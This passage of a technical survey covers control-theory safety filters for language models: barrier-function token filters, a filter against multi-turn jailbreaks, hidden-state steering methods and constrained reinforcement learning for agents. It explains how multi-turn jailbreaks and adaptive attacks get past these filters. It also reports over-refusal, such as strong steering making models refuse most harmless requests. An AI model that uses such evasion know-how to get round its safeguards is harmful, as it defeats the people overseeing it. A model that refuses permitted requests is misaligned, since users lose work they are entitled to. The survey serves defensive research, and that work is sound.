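| r = 1 | 0.324 | 0.660 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

At r = 1, no token may lower the text's positivity score. At this setting, the filter rejected about 350 candidate tokens for each one it allowed, and one text ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The other settings made the text somewhat more positive, but slightly less natural and slightly slower to generate.

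That gain is larger than it would be on ordinary openings, because Miyaoka and Inoue picked openings from which the unfiltered model had already produced a non-positive text, which gave the filter more to correct. The number of blocked tokens does not show how often the filter changed what the model would have written, because it counts every candidate the software rejected, including very improbable ones.

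At r = 0, the paper's condition becomes h(text + token) ≥ 0, which is a blocklist, meaning a filter that rejects a token only if the resulting text is undesirable. The paper mistakenly attributes this equivalence to r = 1, the strictest setting, and advises against r = 1 for that reason. The 2024 version was correct, but it used the parameter α = 1 − r, and the remark probably wasn't updated when the notation changed.

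The correction makes the r = 0 row the blocklist baseline. From r = 0.2 to r = 0.6, the barrier filter was no better than the blocklist on positiveness, and only r = 0.4 was slightly better on naturalness. The number of blocked tokens rises and falls with no clear pattern as r changes. In the 2024 experiment, with a single opening and 100 texts, the blocklist rejected about 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at r = 0.2 and 162 at r = 0.7. A barrier could plausibly lead to fewer rejections, because a text that stays well above zero has fewer candidate tokens that would push it below. But the larger experiment does not reliably reproduce this reduction, so the case for a gradual barrier over a plain blocklist is weak so far.

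### Looking several tokens ahead

A filter that checks every token can reject a sentence that would have been acceptable as a whole. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a strict filter would stop at "clumsy". Their extended version lets the model generate several tokens before the filter checks the score. The filter collects a few blocks that pass the condition and picks one, with more probable blocks more likely to be chosen.

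One test, using blocks of three tokens at r = 0.2, compared the barrier filter with blockwise best-of-K, an existing method that generates K blocks and keeps the one with the highest score, even if that score is low. With two candidates per block, 30% of the best-of-K texts were non-positive, compared with none of the barrier filter's. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts. The barrier filter's texts were also rated more natural (0.722 against 0.592 with two candidates, 0.727 against 0.701 with five). With five candidates, the barrier filter took less than half as long per token.

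Three tokens would probably be too few to save the sentence about clumsiness, because its good part starts later. The theorem about the smallest change does not carry over either. The model already generates probable blocks more often, and the final choice favours them again, so the filter changes the text even when every block passes. This may partly explain why the texts were rated as more natural, but the experiment had no unfiltered run for comparison.

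The absence of non-positive texts is also a weak result, because h decides both which blocks the filter discards and which texts count as positive. The filter discards any block that would bring h below zero, so a text that starts positive according to h has to end positive. Using the same classifier to filter and to evaluate is a common fault in this field. GPT-5-mini, which was not used in the filtering, rated the positiveness of texts from the token-by-token filter at only about 0.36 under most settings. One of these texts was a remark about having seen too many 3D games, followed by a hope for an option in the next release.

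The classifier may also misjudge incomplete text, because it was trained on complete texts. Miyaoka and Inoue note that it may judge "It is a nice day." correctly but misjudge "It is a". A token-by-token filter uses the classifier on incomplete text at nearly every step.

The filter does not require retraining the language model. The builder can replace the classifier or add another, such as one for readability, though each addition leaves fewer permitted tokens. Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka have since used the method to keep a chatbot on topic (*Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*).

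### A barrier function for conversations

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves toward a forbidden request over several turns. The attack is hard to catch in any single message because each one looks like a natural follow-up. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter that tracks the conversation and checks each new user message before the model sees it. The filter therefore blocks the user's input rather than the model's actions.

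The filter first turns the message into a vector of 768 numbers with an existing language-embedding model. It also keeps a latent state, another 768 numbers, which stands for the conversation so far and starts at zero. A small network f updates the state after each message:

x(next) = f(x, u),

where u is the vector for the message. A second network predicts the vector of the model's reply from the new state. This prediction is only needed in training, where it forces the state to retain whatever influences the reply.

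A third network estimates how a judge would score the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the attack has succeeded. From its estimates the filter computes a danger score,

d(x, u) = p(5) − the largest of p(1), p(2), p(3) and p(4),

and blocks the message if d ≥ −η, where η is a threshold that the operator chooses. (The sign is the reverse of the usual one for a barrier function, because here a positive number means danger.) With η = 0, the filter blocks a message if 5 is the most likely score. If the estimates for the scores 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, then d is 0.1 and the filter blocks the message. If they are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.4, then d is −0.05 and the message passes, although the estimated chance of a harmful reply is 40% in both cases.

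Hu, Robey and Liu trained the networks on about 5,300 conversations in which automated attackers used four methods against GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o served as the judge and scored every turn. The training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- the error in predicting the reply's vector
- the error in predicting the judge's score
- a safe-set loss, which pushes d below the threshold on safe turns and above it on unsafe ones
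- an invariance loss, which penalises the networks if the next message already counts as dangerous, except near the end of a conversation, where the attack may be about to succeed.

With η = 0, training the filter with the invariance loss reduced one attack method's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 38.5% to 13.5%.

### What the dialogue theorem assumes

The barrier function is the highest danger score that any plausible next message could reach from the present state, plus η. If its value is negative now and stays negative after every plausible message at every turn, then by the theorem the conversation never produces a harmful reply. The condition does not limit how fast this value may rise as long as it stays negative, so it corresponds to r = 0 rather than to a gradual barrier.

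Nobody can compute a maximum over all plausible messages, so for training, Hu, Robey and Liu assume that the messages in their attack data are the most dangerous ones possible at each turn. In use, the filter scores only the message that has arrived. The guarantee then depends on whether the networks correctly predict the judge's output and whether the judge identifies harm correctly.

Checking one message at a time is more defensible in a chat than it was for the contract, because a chatbot can usually still refuse at any turn before the harmful reply. This does not hold when the user assembles a harmful answer from pieces that each looked acceptable.

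The update rule also makes the state depend on the user's messages but not on the model's actual replies. This makes the filter easy to attach to any model, but it cannot detect that a model has already disclosed something or that it has refused. In effect, the filter works as if the model replied roughly as GPT-3.5-turbo would.

Hu, Robey and Liu also tried an attack adapted to the filter, but it succeeded barely more often than the original attack (43.5% against 43.0%). From three candidate messages, the adapted attack chose the one with the *highest* danger score, which the filter is most likely to block. An attacker trying to get past the filter would look for harmful requests with a low score, so this test is weak evidence that the filter is robust. Hu, Robey and Liu expect that stronger attacks could get around the filter.

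### Results and the choice of threshold

The filter transferred well to models not used in its training. Across three attack methods, it reduced the attack success rate from 32.5–35.5% to 4–15% on GPT-5 and from 25–54% to 11–30% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 5.2% to 12.2% for GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 7.4% for Claude. GPT-4o labeled which attacks succeeded, both in these tests and in the training data.

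The threshold η has a large effect on the results below, which are for Llama 3 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a question that the filter blocks counts as a wrong answer.

| Threshold η | MMLU score | Success of one attack method |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 66.0 | 42.5% |
| 0 | 63.8 | 12.0% |
| 0.0002 | 62.8 | 7.5% |
| 0.0004 | 60.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.0006 | 55.8 | 4.0% |
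| 0.0008 | 51.2 | 4.0% |
| 0.001 | 46.7 | 4.0% |

At a threshold of 0.001, the filter blocked almost three in ten of the questions the model would have answered correctly. Hu, Robey and Liu explain that these questions have no surrounding conversation and cover knowledge absent from the training data, which came entirely from attacks. They recommend a threshold of 0.0005 instead.

One sample conversation helps explain the filter's sensitivity to the threshold η. Its danger scores start at −0.56 and −0.62, then jump to −0.0010 and −0.0011 while the replies are still harmless. The sixth message scores 0.0002 and the filter blocks it. The attacker's replacement scores −0.0009, passes at η = 0, and gets a harmless reply. The filter would have blocked the replacement too at η = 0.001. If many messages score this close to zero, a tiny change in the threshold affects many decisions, and the score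 is a poor measure of distance from failure.

### Tests by other researchers

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the released filter on Llama 3.1 8B with seven attack methods and 120 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 50.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% without a defence. Success rates varied widely by method, with two methods succeeding only 7.5% of the time and two others more than 85%. With the filter, the model fully answered 87.5% of harmless but sensitive requests, down from 93.0%.

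These results look much worse than the original paper's headline figures, most of which come from a threshold of 0.001, whereas Miah and colleagues used 0. At a threshold of 0, the two papers largely agree on the methods both tested. For one method, Hu, Robey and Liu reported that attack success fell from 45.0% to 36.0% on Llama 3 8B, and Miah and colleagues found a drop from 74.2% to 60.0%, about a fifth in both cases. For another, it fell from 42.5% to 12.0% in the original paper and from 45.0% to 7.5% in the new test. A stricter threshold would presumably have stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless questions.

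Whether the filter was trained on an attack does not explain how well it blocks that attack. The attack whose success rate fell by only a fifth was in the training data, while the success rate of one published in 2026 fell from 86.7% to 7.5%. This makes it hard to predict how well the filter will work against new attacks. Results varied just as widely in two other tests. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the filter cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 24.0%, but in *MT-JailBench* (2026), a different attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on two larger models.

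Miah and colleagues ran their comparison to evaluate their own defence, which has no barrier function. They trained the language model to write an assessment before each reply. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, weighs an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one, and decides whether to answer fully, answer within limits or decline. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, and the model fully answered 93.3% of the harmless requests. The two attack methods left out of its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 31.7% against the barrier filter. The assessment adds about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 520 under attack. Unlike the barrier filter, the method requires retraining the model.

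## Steering a model's hidden states away from unsafe regions

A filter can also act inside the language model, before the model produces any text. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds one hidden state (a vector of numbers) for every token. The last token's vector at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token, so a filter that changes a hidden state changes what the model is about to write. The size of that change can be measured as the squared distance between the old and new vectors, so the least-change quadratic program applies directly. Nobody can tell from a vector whether the text will be harmful, so the boundary of the safe region has to come from a trained classifier.

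### Controlling a transformer through its first token

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) prove the most general theorem in this area in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*. They model the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as a control system in which depth is treated as time. Each layer shifts every token's vector through attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. If the shifts are small, the layers approximate a continuous motion described by a differential equation.

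Silvestre and colleagues then change the architecture in one place. A filter moves the first token's vector with a control input u, while all other tokens follow the model's own dynamics. This resembles putting a fixed prefix before the prompt, except that the prefix changes from layer to layer. A classifier c gives a toxicity score to the text so far plus the token that the last vector predicts. With θ as the highest acceptable score, the barrier function is

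h = θ − c(y),

where y is the last token's vector.

The control input does not appear in ḣ, because h depends only on the last token and u moves only the first. But attention carries the first token's movement into the last token's velocity, so u does appear in the second derivative of h. Control engineers say that h has relative degree two, meaning that they have to differentiate it twice before the control appears. As with the car on the race track, the barrier condition then has to apply to a function that includes the rate of approach:

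h₁ = ḣ + α(h), with the requirement ḣ₁ ≥ −α₁(h₁),

where α₁ is a function of the same type as α. Take a car 20 m from a wall, with α(h) = 0.5h. At 8 m/s, h₁ is −8 + 10 = 2, and strong enough brakes can keep it from turning negative. At 12 m/s, h₁ is −2, so the car is outside the protected set even though it has hit nothing.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that h is a second-order CBF under two conditions. The classifier's score must change in at least one direction wherever the filter may have to act, and the first token must be able to push the last one in every direction. The second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights, because it fails only where a certain determinant is zero. That determinant is an analytic function of the weights and is not zero everywhere, so its zeros have measure zero. Controlling a single token is therefore enough, and a very broad class of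 smooth classifiers can serve as barrier functions.

The proof of the "almost every" claim fixes a state and shows that the condition holds there for almost all weights. A trained model has fixed weights and passes through many states, so the condition could still fail at some of them. A builder would have to check it for the actual weights at every state the model may visit. The theorem also covers only one pass through the layers, which produces one token. The next token starts a new pass, and the guarantee applies to it only if the new starting point is also in the safe set. The paper contains no controller design and no experiments.

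### Keeping a fixed distance from the boundary

A CBF keeps h from turning negative but lets it stay arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error in the classifier could be enough for failure. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) address this in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They keep the same model of the transformer and add a barrier Lyapunov function, which is a penalty that grows without limit as h falls toward a chosen distance ε. One version is

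V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 4.62 at h = 0.101. The filter enforces

V̇ ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β is a positive rate and h_c is a target distance larger than ε. Below h_c the penalty has to shrink, so h has to rise. Above h_c it may fall at a limited rate. Singh and colleagues prove that h never drops below h_c or its starting value, whichever is smaller. The proof requires that h start above ε without falling too fast, and that the two conditions on the classifier and the first token hold along the way.

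Keeping a distance from the threshold also helps when the classifier is not smooth enough for the theory. If a smooth substitute's score differs from the real classifier's by at most 0.03, and the filter keeps the substitute's score at least 0.1 from the threshold, the real score stays at least 0.07 from it.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a plain CBF filter, but their filter used far more control effort (24.2 against 0.43). In 1.3% of runs, h still fell below ε, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps are the cause, since the theorem assumes continuous control. The experiment also omits an obvious comparison with a CBF filter whose toxicity threshold is lowered by 0.1,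 which would in theory keep the same minimum distance, perhaps with less effort.

Both papers analyse an idealised transformer, and Singh and colleagues are explicit about what it leaves out:

- Real models have a limited number of discrete layers, so the vectors jump instead of moving smoothly.
- Models usually sample the next token, so an acceptable vector can still produce an unlikely and toxic word.
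- In most language models, causal masking prevents a token from attending to later ones. Singh and colleagues list this as not modelled, though Silvestre and colleagues state that their results hold with it.
- Computers work with finite precision.
- The theory puts no limit on the control input, and the required correction grows without bound where the classifier's gradient approaches zero.

Singh and colleagues therefore claim nothing about deployed models. The methods tried on real models use little of this theory. They edit the hidden state of the token the model is currently producing and learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states from labelled examples.

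### A safe region with flat sides

Chen, As and Krause (2025) introduced one such method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. A small network first turns a hidden state into a longer list of features f, most of them close to zero. The safe region is then a polytope, a shape with flat sides, given by the inequalities

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every side k,

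where training determines the vectors φ_k and the limits ξ_k. Training pushes each safe example inside all the sides and each unsafe example outside at least one. During generation, SaP checks the hidden state before each token. If the state is outside the region, a few steps of gradient descent search for a nearby state inside it. SaP does not limit how fast the state may approach a side, so it enforces a constraint but is not a CBF.

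The training data was labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", yet some sides of SaP's polytope learned to respond to particular subjects, such as kidnapping or bullying. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores barely changed.

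An ordinary neural classifier of the same size distinguished safe from unsafe text more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama2-7B). But steering with the classifier stopped fewer attacks than steering with the polytope. A classifier only has to be right about states that occur naturally, while steering follows the classifier's gradient to states that may never have occurred.

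Chen and colleagues also report that SaP can make Ministral-8B write incoherent text under many attacks. Incoherent text rarely counts as a successful attack, so a low attack success rate can hide damage to the model. MMLU does not detect this damage either, because its questions are harmless and seldom trigger steering.

### How BarrierSteer learns and corrects

Tran and colleagues' BarrierSteer replaces the flat sides with neural networks and the search with a formula. To get training data, they ran nine attack methods on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and used the benchmark's classifier to label each response as safe or unsafe. They then gave every token the label of its response, which produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model, all from layer 20. Even a harmless opening such as "Here is" is labelled unsafe if it begins an unsafe response. The networks therefore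 learn to predict how a response will end as well as to judge what it contains so far.

Four networks, b₁ to b₄, each map a hidden state z to a number. Training minimises two losses. For a safe state, the loss is the sum of max(0, −b_k(z)) over the networks, which is zero when all four values are non-negative. For an unsafe state, the loss is max(0, min b_k(z) + ε), which is zero when at least one value is −ε or lower. Neither loss depends on how the state moves from one token to the next.

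Motion enters only when the filter runs. Let v = z_t − z_{t−1} be the nominal step, the difference between the hidden states of two successive tokens. The filter looks for the closest step u that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − v‖² over u, subject to ∇b(z_t)·u ≥ −α·b(z_t),

and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. Here α is a positive constant that sets the strength of the steering. With one constraint and g = ∇b(z_t), the solution is

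u = v + g · max(0, −(g·v + α·b)) / ‖g‖².

In two dimensions, let the nominal step be (1, 0), the gradient (−1, 0), the barrier value 0.5 and α = 0.5. The step would lower the barrier value at a rate of 1, but the condition allows a rate of at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The excess is 0.75, so the formula adds 0.75 × (−1, 0) to the nominal step, giving a corrected step of (0.25, 0).

The published algorithm, however, would not make this correction. It leaves the hidden state alone as long as every barrier is non-negative, so at a value of 0.5 it would allow the full step. It solves the program only after the nominal step has reached a state with a negative value. If that value is −0.5 and everything else is the same, the corrected step is (−0.25, 0), which moves the state back toward the safe side. With α = 0.01, the corrected step is (−0.005, 0), which still cancels the whole move toward the unsafe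 side. This probably explains why very weak steering already stops many attacks. Because BarrierSteer acts only after a barrier turns negative, it lacks the main feature of a barrier filter, which is to slow the state's approach to the boundary.

The CBF definition is easy to satisfy here because the assumed dynamics, ż = u, let the filter move the hidden state in any direction. A suitable step exists wherever the barrier's gradient is not zero. But the language model produces the next token's hidden state, and the assumed dynamics don't predict where that state will be. Tran and colleagues describe their theorem as local and conditional on the learned barriers, and they state that one correction may leave the hidden state outside the safe region.

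### Merging several constraints

A quadratic program with many constraints takes time to solve, so BarrierSteer normally merges its barriers into one:

B(z) = −(1/κ) · ln( Σ exp(−κ·b_k(z)) ).

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so if B is non-negative, every constraint holds. The constant κ sets how closely B follows the smallest value. For two barriers at 0.2 and 0.5, B is almost exactly 0.2 when κ = 100 but −0.35 when κ = 1, even though both constraints hold.

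On Qwen2-1.5B, the merged formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 34 for the full quadratic program and 191 for SaP's search. The difference in total time is smaller because the total also includes running the language model. Generating one set of responses took 35 seconds without a filter, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether barriers for different harms work together. They trained one barrier for each of 14 categories, such as privacy, fraud and violence, and applied them to Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful responses was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14 merged.

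That last figure depends on an extreme setting, κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, B is then roughly the average barrier value minus 264 (100·ln 14). Unless the networks' outputs are in the hundreds, B is far below zero even when a state meets every constraint, and any correction based on it is enormous. At κ = 50, where B stays close to the smallest barrier value, the harmful share was 7.6%, worse than the average single barrier. With the full quadratic program, which doesn't merge the barriers, it was 1.8%.

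The composition test used strong steering (α = 1) and did not measure whether the responses were still useful. Other experiments suggest they may not have been. On Gemma-2-9B with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71.0 to 44.3. The test is therefore weak evidence that builders can add barriers for new harms with little loss of usefulness.

### BarrierSteer under attack

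In the main experiment, Tran and colleagues used 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The standard attacks are the nine methods used in training. The adaptive attack was not used in training and optimises against the model while the filter is running. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the refusals are of harmless requests in XSTest. Each cell gives the percentage first without BarrierSteer, then with it.

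| Model | Standard attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

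BarrierSteer cuts the success rate of the standard attacks almost to zero on every model, a better result than any of the six other defences in the comparison. With SaP, for instance, 23.9% of attacks on Ministral-8B still succeeded, much more than the 3.3% reported in SaP's own paper. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter test, in which the harmful requests are new to the filter. However, the HarmBench classifier both labelled the training data and scored the results.

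The filter's results against the adaptive attack range from excellent on Llama2-7B to poor on Gemma-2-9B, where the attack still succeeded 53% of the time (standard deviation 23 percentage points between runs). So a success rate of zero on standard attacks is very weak evidence that the filter will stop an attacker who adapts to it. On Llama2-7B, adding safety reminders to the prompt worked about as well, with a 2% attack success rate, but it raised refusals of harmless requests to 68% and halved the GSM8K score.

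BarrierSteer cut Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score by almost half, and the score was just as low at a tenth of the strength. SaP and two methods that steer in a fixed direction lowered it by about as much. The loss may therefore come from how these methods edit this model's hidden states rather than from the barrier.

The strength α matters a great deal, as the results for Qwen2-1.5B show:

| Strength α | Standard attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
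|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Strong steering stops nearly all adaptive attacks on this model, but it also makes the model refuse three quarters of harmless requests and lose a third of its MMLU score. On Gemma-2-9B, stronger steering did not reliably reduce even the adaptive attack's success rate, which stayed between 53% and 73% at every strength tested.

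Tran and colleagues write that the main results use α = 0.01, but their detailed figures show that only the Qwen2-1.5B results do. The results for the other three models use 0.1. With 0.01 throughout, the adaptive attack would have succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma-2-9B (more often than with no filter), 61% on Ministral-8B and 19% on Llama2-7B. With 0.1 throughout, Qwen2-1.5B would have refused 60% of harmless requests. The main table thus shows how the method performs when α suits each model, and a developer would have to find that value without looking at the test results.

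Two further experiments help explain the gains. When Tran and colleagues used the learned barriers only to decide when to steer, and then pushed the state in a fixed direction, attacks on Gemma-2-9B still succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the type of push, so the direction of the correction matters as well as the detection. In the test with 14 categories, replacing the neural barriers with linear ones raised the harmful share from 0.9% to 2.9%. Tran and colleagues also credit nonlinear boundaries for their lead over SaP, but that comparison is less clear because SaP's feature network already makes its boundary nonlinear in the hidden state, and the two methods also steer differently.

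### Predicting where a response is heading

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis, the other main approach from control theory, which researchers had already used on the latent states of robots. Reachability analysis centers on the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time horizon. For text, this tube contains the hidden states from which the model will go on to write something offensive.

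They estimate this tube for a model that nobody steers and that always picks the most probable token. Their value function is therefore

V(z_t) = min of l over the present and all later tokens,

without the maximum over actions in the safety value function defined earlier. A negative value means that the response will turn offensive if the model continues as it is, not that failure is unavoidable. This makes the warning cautious, since steering might still save the response. If V were exact, a positive value would also show that leaving the model alone is safe.

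The margin l is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier trained on tweets, that the text so far is offensive. Karnik and Bansal generated responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and trained V in two ways. The simpler version gives every token the margin of the finished response, much like the labels in BarrierSteer. The other uses a recursion from reinforcement learning:

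V(z_t) = (1 − γ)·l(z_t) + γ·min{ l(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) },

with the discount factor γ = 0.99. The two differ when a response turns offensive and then recovers, as in this four-token example (with γ rounded up to 1):

| Token | Margin l | Value by the recursion | Value by the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

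The recursion gives a warning from the first token, while the simpler version misses the insult because the finished text scores as acceptable.

On Llama2-7B, the recursion-based monitor caught 98.5% of the offensive responses but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. About 10% of that model's responses were offensive, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. The simpler version caught 96.0% of the offensive responses and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Depending on the model, the first correct warning came on average between the 7th and 12th tokens with the recursion and between the 10th and 29th with the simpler version. The recursion's warnings may come earlier partly because it raises alarms more often.

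The filter steers only when V is below a threshold. It then draws random changes to the hidden state from a ball of radius R and applies the one that gives the highest V. This rule does not favour small changes, although Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose R = 100, even though no hidden state at that layer was longer than 80. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a change drawn uniformly from the ball would almost always be longer than the state it alters.

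On prompts that had led to offensive responses, steering with the recursion made 85% of the responses acceptable on Qwen2-1.5B, 73% on Llama2-7B, 69% on Ministral-8B, 67% on gpt-oss-20b and 54% on Falcon-7B. SaP made between 12% and 40% acceptable in the same test. The steered responses were less closely related to their prompts, especially on Qwen2-1.5B and Ministral-8B. In one example, Llama2-7B had begun to describe sexual violence, and the steered version included a question about how "you feel if you were in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

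Across all prompts, the gains were smaller. The share of acceptable responses rose from 92.0% to 96.8% on Qwen2-1.5B and only from 98.1% to 98.3% on gpt-oss-20b. If steering had repaired 85% of Qwen2-1.5B's offensive responses and left the others acceptable, its share would have reached about 98.8%, so steering seems to have made some harmless responses offensive. The same classifier supplied the training margins and scored these results. Karnik and Bansal note that their tests cover only offensive language, not misinformation, jailbreaks or other harms.

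### Why a safe region does not guarantee safe text

Even if a filter kept every hidden state inside its learned safe region, the text could still be harmful, partly because the region reflects only the examples and labels used in training. Tran and colleagues note that a harm missing from the data may have no boundary at all. Steering also creates hidden states unlike those the classifier learned from. A high score for such a state may mean that the text will be safe, that it will be nonsense, or that the classifier is wrong.

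The filter also acts partway through the model, and the layers after layer 20 combine the corrected vector with information from earlier tokens before the model picks a word. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden state the classifier labels safe can still lead to unsafe text. Ruling this out would require a bound on what the later layers and the choice of words can do to the vector, and none of these methods has one.

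An agent's text causes harm through the actions it triggers, so the harm depends partly on the environment. For example, a command to delete a customer record is harmless if an up-to-date backup exists but disastrous otherwise. If nothing in the transcript indicates whether a backup exists, the model's hidden state is the same in both cases, and so is the value of any barrier function computed from it.

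## Training a monitor and a recovery policy by reinforcement learning

A filter that learns from the consequences of actions can detect things that text labels don't record, such as whether a deletion destroyed the only copy of a customer record. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator, a program scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Some methods keep average harm below a limit, and others try to avoid failure at every step. A safety filter needs the stricter aim, but most work on language-model agents so far has limited average harm.

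### Limits on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward for the task and a separate cost for harm, and solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and d is a budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for a run in which the agent loses a customer record and 0 for any other run. A budget of d = 0.01 then allows a loss in 1% of runs. The agent meets this limit if its losses are scattered at random, but also if it loses the record every time it receives one particular, fairly rare request. *Physical AI* notes accordingly that a limit on expected cost cannot certify individual actions, which is what a filter has to do. (The makers of SaP, Chen and colleagues, started from the same framework, with each token as an action, before they replaced the cost limits with the sides of a polytope.)

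Training usually handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward:

L = E[total reward] − λ·(E[total cost] − d).

While the agent exceeds its budget, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. Once the agent is under budget, λ falls and training shifts back toward the task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) instead combines safety and the other goals into one overall score for agents that use tools. This is simpler, but a large enough reward for finishing the task can outweigh the harm.

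In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted the multiplier to GRPO, a common way to train language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the trainer adds up reward and cost before this step, the component that varies more dominates. With equal multipliers, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts five times as much as a cost with a standard deviation of 0.1, and raising one multiplier also shifts the effective weight of everything else. They therefore standardise reward and cost separately and then combine them. In a gridworld with lava and a draining battery, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their version kept to its limits better and performed the task as well or better.

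Rare harms remain a problem for any method that compares runs within a group. If 1% of runs cause a loss and each group has eight runs, about 92% of the groups contain no loss, so training on those groups teaches the agent nothing about that harm.

### A medical agent trained under limits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, applied this method to a language-model agent in the role of a general practitioner. The benchmark has 2,428 cases from real visits, and another language model plays the patient. The agent can ask questions, examine, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer the patient to a specialist. The costs count missed referrals, needless referrals and money spent on tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once with ordinary GRPO and once with the constrained version:

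| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct diagnoses | Required referrals missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Of the 201 test patients who needed a referral, the constrained agent missed 165 and the ordinary agent missed 168. A difference of three patients is hardly evidence that explicit limits help with missed referrals, the most dangerous error. The difference in needless referrals, about seven patients out of 284, is not much larger. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the safety multiplier at 6, so the penalty could stop growing before the agent met its limit. They state that the method offers no formal guarantee and that the result is far from clinically acceptable.

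Larger models without this training also made many referral errors. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy (70.0%) but missed 67.2% of the required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% but referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated. Some of these errors may reflect local custom, since the correct answers follow the referral norms of the institution that supplied the records.

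### What ReGuard tries to learn

Pandya and colleagues' filter, ReGuard (short for Recovery Guardrail), pursues the stricter aim. Its training maximises the smallest safety margin the agent will ever reach, so neither many steps with a wide margin nor a finished task can make up for one failure.

The agent observes the true state s of the world only through text, so the filter encodes the recent texts and actions as a latent state z. One latent state can fit several states of the world, as with the backup that the transcript doesn't mention. A cautious filter would classify a latent state as safe only if every state of the world that fits it is safe. Pandya and colleagues mention this robust version, but to simplify the presentation they treat each latent state as if it corresponded to a single state of the world.

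The filter learns a function Q(z, a), which scores an action a taken in latent state z:

Q(z, a) = min{ l(s⁺), E[V(z⁺)] }, with V(z) = max over a of Q(z, a).

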